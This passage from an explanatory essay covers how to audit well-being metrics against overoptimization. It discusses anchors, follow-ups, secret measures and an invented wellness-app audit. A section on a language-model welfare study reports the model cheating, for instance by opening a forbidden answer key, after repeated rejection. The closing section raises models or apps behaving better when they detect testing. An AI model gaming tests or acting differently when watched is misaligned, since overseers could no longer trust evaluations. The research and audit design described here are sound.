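where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the divergence that the builder allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. Since *K* is itself close to log *n* − 1, the number of options a builder can safely search grows roughly in proportion to the calibration data. The benefit grows much more slowly. By their upper bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, even if every comparison is relevant.

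These results come from text and from a model in which learning the value of one option reveals nothing about the others, so the exact limits won't carry over to happiness. They still suggest multiplying the number of options at each test level, for example by picking the best of 10, then 100, then 1,000. They also suggest expecting problems early if the builder calibrated the composite on only a few hundred cases.

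### Two anchors from different routes

A held-out measure can show that something is wrong, but it doesn't show how large the composite's error is. The scores alone can't reveal the error that all the measures share, so the builder needs an anchor. Suppose an interviewer visits users and rates their well-being. The composite equals the true value plus an error *e*, the interviewer's rating equals the true value plus an error *a*, and the gap between the two is *e* − *a*. If the errors are unrelated,

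variance of the gap = var(*e*) + var(*a*).

Suppose the composite's error variance is 0.4 and the interviewer's is 0.8. The builder sees only that the gap between their scores has a variance of 1.2, which a perfect interviewer and a composite with three times the error variance would also produce. The interviewer's mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all four measures. If she interviews a man on a bad day and rates him too low, all four measures seem too high by the same amount, and the spread between them doesn't change.

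The two-anchor method described earlier removes this confusion. If the second anchor, such as a scale built from records of sick leave and missed rent, has an error *b*, the product of the two gaps for each person is

(*e* − *a*)(*e* − *b*) = *e*² − *ea* − *eb* + *ab*.

If the errors average zero and are unrelated, each of the last three terms averages zero over many people. That leaves the average of *e*², which is 0.4 no matter how noisy the anchors are.

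The builder can then separate the shared error from the rest. If each measure's error has a shared part and a separate part, the separate parts contribute the average squared spread divided by *J* − 1 to the composite's error variance, where *J* is the number of measures. With four measures, an average squared spread of 0.6, and a composite error variance of 0.4, the separate parts contribute 0.2 and the shared part contributes the other 0.2. Adding more measures of the same kind could therefore remove at most half of the error variance.

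The method can overestimate or underestimate the composite's error. If the anchors share an error, perhaps because a friend and a sister have heard the same cheerful story, their shared variance inflates the estimate. If an anchor shares an error with the composite, the estimate comes out too low. This second failure is more dangerous, because the same story could mislead both, and the audit would then find almost no error. Afrin and Shihab consider a pair of anchors most credible when they work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge, and less credible when they are two closely related language models.

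The estimate is also noisy. If the errors are normally distributed and the records have an error variance of 1.2, an estimate of 0.4 from 100 people has a margin of error of about ±0.28. Reducing that margin to ±0.09 takes about 1,000 people.

### Following people up after it ends

A single-session test misses effects that build up slowly. Anderson and colleagues write that such tests of chatbots tend to miss harms such as regret, hardened beliefs, escalating relationships and gradual over-reliance, and they would ask about regret weeks later. They would also look for good effects, such as better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Psychologists have validated questionnaires for several such outcomes.

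The follow-up should come after the intervention has stopped. While a man is still taking a drug or receiving daily praise, his answers reflect the drug or the praise. Asking him a day after it stops and again a month later helps show how the service affected him. If the gain is gone after a day, the service was probably acting on his mood directly. If he ends up lower than people who never used the service, he may have come to depend on it.

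A service may still be helping someone after the gain in their reported happiness fades. People get used to good things, so someone who joined a choir may report the same life satisfaction within months as they did before joining, yet still be better off for having friends there. The builder should therefore ask whether that person still goes to the choir, as well as how they feel.

People who don't reply can also change the result. Suppose 300 of 400 users answer and have gained 0.4 on average. If the 100 who didn't answer lost 0.8 on average, the true average gain is 0.1. The auditor can follow up with a random sample of those who didn't answer, and should compare reply rates between people who used the service and people who didn't. Someone other than the service should ask the questions, since users may not want to disappoint an app they have talked to every day.

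### Withholding and rotating measures

The people or systems being judged can't aim at a measure if they don't know which one will count. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) compares a secret metric to an exam, where pupils know the subject but not the questions. Secrecy works best when everyone understands the goal but can't easily guess the measure. It also suits an audit meant only to measure, since nobody needs to hear the results.

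Secrecy wears off when people can infer the measure from rewards or repeated feedback. It also fails if the evaluators are judged on the results, or if someone can pressure them, as happened at the World Bank. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret measure once and then changing it, as schools do with exams.

Repeated testing can make a secret measure unreliable, even if the developer is honest and never learns what the measure is. If each unsafe version of an app has a 5 per cent chance of passing the check by luck, a developer who submits 20 such versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, even if the auditor reports only "pass" or "fail" each time. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or use a new measure for each.

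Rotating measures requires a long list to draw from. In *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2022) argue for using a slate of metrics, because a single one, such as the time people spend watching videos, is only a proxy for their satisfaction. A slate gives the auditor measures to hold back, but a longer one doesn't help if the same trick works on every measure. For example, Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects won't prevent cheating.

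An auditor who can't keep the list secret can publish it and pick measures from it at random afterwards. This reduces gaming, though in Ball's model of manipulation it does so no more than a low weight would. For example, a head teacher who knows the pupil survey has a 50% chance of counting for half the score will coach pupils as much as if it always counted for a quarter. A lottery also rewards people unequally for the same work, and Manheim warns that participants may see it as unfair. He suggests letting an uninvolved third party choose, and only letting them drop parts of a list that everyone has seen. This suits a government index better than secrecy does, because citizens have a claim to know how officials judge them.

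### Three tests tried on a language model

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) propose three tests for whether several indicators in a language model reflect one underlying state. They examine functional welfare, meaning behaviour that resembles signs of high or low welfare in people and varies with how well a model represents itself as doing at its goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

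- **Convergence:** independent indicators should move together when something changes the state.
- **Prediction elsewhere:** the state should predict behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it.
- **Identical histories:** if training seems to have changed the state, the trained model and the original should still differ when both continue the same conversation.

The last test is needed because a model reads its own earlier replies. If a model has only learned to write calmly, it will later respond to a calmer conversation, and may look calmer for that reason alone.

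They tried the tests on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. To induce frustration, they rejected its answers to impossible puzzles, rejected its answers to ordinary requests, or had another AI model dismiss whatever it said. In a fourth setting, the user was distressed but didn't reject its answers. In matched conversations, Gemma had the same task without the pressure. Their indicators included an AI judge's frustration rating from 0 to 10, a standard questionnaire on negative feelings, and probes that estimate emotions from the model's internal activity.

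Gemma only partly passed the convergence test. Four rejections of ordinary requests raised judged frustration to 4.6, compared with 0.3 in the matched conversations, and the other indicators also moved towards distress. But the setting with the largest effect differed between indicators. Compared with the matched conversations, the judge's rating rose most for ordinary requests, the questionnaire score for the dismissive partner, and the desperation probe's reading for the distressed user. The judge rated the puzzles as very frustrating, but they hardly moved the frustration probe.

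The result for prediction was also mixed. In 72 new scenarios, the researchers gave Gemma a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65 per cent of the time after seven rejections and 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. The probes predicted this misbehaviour, but the judge's rating of frustration did not. The odds of misbehaviour rose by about 31 per cent for each standard deviation increase in the probe reading. Rejection didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic. Pushing its internal activity towards desperation didn't increase misbehaviour, though the pushes were small.

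Trained versions of Gemma passed the test with identical histories. One version was trained on its own correct mathematics solutions, narrated in a neutral tone. Given the original model's conversations, it misbehaved 48 per cent of the time instead of 65, and its probe readings were lower. However, it also behaved better after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement was unrelated to rejection. Only two versions clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes, and both became worse at correcting errors.

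The most useful experiment would be to train only the self-reports and see whether the other indicators change too. Jhaveri and colleagues list this among the interventions they tried, training one version to give positive reports and another to give distressed ones. They publish no result for it, so whether the other indicators changed remains unknown. They argue that a model's reports are easy to change through training, citing an earlier study in which a few hundred training examples removed the frustration that Gemma expressed.

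Xiao and colleagues object that indicators of a model's functional welfare can't be validated, because developers shape both the model and its indicators, and no outside failure would expose a bad indicator. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only so far as it explains behaviour, so training that shifts all the relevant behaviour together really has changed functional welfare. This reply doesn't work for measures of human happiness, because a drug that shifts every sign of happiness in a person may still leave him no better off.

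The tests themselves carry over better. A builder can check whether a composite fitted to people's evenings at home predicts how they cope with a bad week at work. As a counterpart to the test with identical histories, an auditor can give users and non-users of a service the same short description of a stranger's life and ask where that stranger stands on the Cantril ladder. If users place the stranger higher, the service may have changed how they use the scale, and some of the gain in their own scores may be spurious.

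### An invented audit

Suppose a company has a wellness app that sends each user one suggestion a day. The app's score is the average of four measures: a mood rating, a smile score from the phone's camera, how slow the user's resting pulse is, and hours of sleep. The figures below are invented.

The auditor first measures how much each of 1,000 ordinary suggestions changes the score, and scales these changes so that their variance is 1. Using two anchors, an interviewer's rating and a scale based on work and health records, the auditor estimates that error accounts for 0.4 of this variance. The remaining 0.6 reflects real changes in happiness, so if noise were the only problem, 60 per cent of any gain in the score should be real.

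Volunteers in the baseline group get random suggestions from a list that counsellors have approved. In the other groups, the app picks the suggestion with the highest predicted score from 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. Each group uses the app for six weeks and answers a follow-up four weeks later. The auditor has also chosen a measure at random without the company's knowledge, the number of evenings that users spend with other people. The table gives gains over the baseline group, each accurate to within about 0.2.

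| | Baseline | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-measure score | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Real gain expected if noise is the only problem | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Loneliness questionnaire (held out) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Interviewer's rating | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Work and health records | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Evenings with other people (undisclosed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
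| Cantril ladder, four weeks after the end | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Before the trial, the auditor writes down two grounds for stopping: both anchors fall more than 0.3 short of the expected gain, or the follow-up isn't clearly above the baseline. Each level starts only if the previous one has passed.

The app passes the test at the best of 10. At the best of 100, the score has risen by another point but neither anchor has moved, which leaves them 0.6 and 0.7 short. The auditor should stop the app there as soon as the anchor results come in, without waiting for the follow-up, which would later have confirmed the decision. The last column shows that if the app had continued, its users would have ended up less satisfied than people who got random suggestions, while the score reached its highest value.

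The app would have passed the held-out questionnaire at every level, because users fill it in on the same phone and in the same mood as the rating the app is trying to raise. According to the app's records, it mostly suggested walks and calls to friends at the best of 10. At the best of 100, it often sent praise just before the mood question and a breathing exercise just before the pulse reading, and it told people to stay in and go to bed early.

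The auditor can also use Gao and colleagues' formula to estimate whether a level between 10 and 100 is worth testing. Fitted to the average of the two anchors at 10 and 100, the curve peaks near the best of 28, with a gain of 0.90 compared with 0.85 at the best of 10. On this estimate, pushing harder than the best of 10 would add almost nothing, though nobody has shown that the formula holds for people.

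### After a pass

Suppose the company launches the app at the best of 10 after 600 volunteers used it at that level without serious harm. By a standard statistical rule, up to about 3 in 600 users could still be at risk, or 5,000 in a million. Harm to these users may not show up in an average, and a small trial may not include any of them. If 2 per cent of people are easily led, as in the experiment with simulated users, a panel of 40 volunteers has a 45 per cent chance of containing none.

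The anchors can also miss a problem that nobody involved notices. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model was itself a stand-in for what people want, so their experiments could not detect a mismatch between the two. Similarly, an interviewer could overlook a slow loss of freedom or meaning that work records also don't show, and the app would pass.

A passing result is also reliable only if the app behaves the same way outside the trial. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they used in 2022 to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. Jhaveri and colleagues note that designers of AI tests already have to consider whether a model can tell it is being tested. An app that could distinguish the auditor's volunteers from paying customers could treat the volunteers better. Auditors can make this harder by sampling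 ordinary customers who have agreed to take part, without telling the company which ones.

A passed test applies only to the amount of optimization pressure the auditor tried, and the pressure in the app can increase without anyone deciding to increase it. If the company's writers add new messages every week, the app may soon be choosing from 100 candidates instead of 10. Manheim advises setting a fixed date for reviewing any metric, along with events that trigger an earlier review. For this app, those events could include a doubling of the number of candidates, a new kind of suggestion, or a month in which the score rises while users spend fewer evenings with other people.
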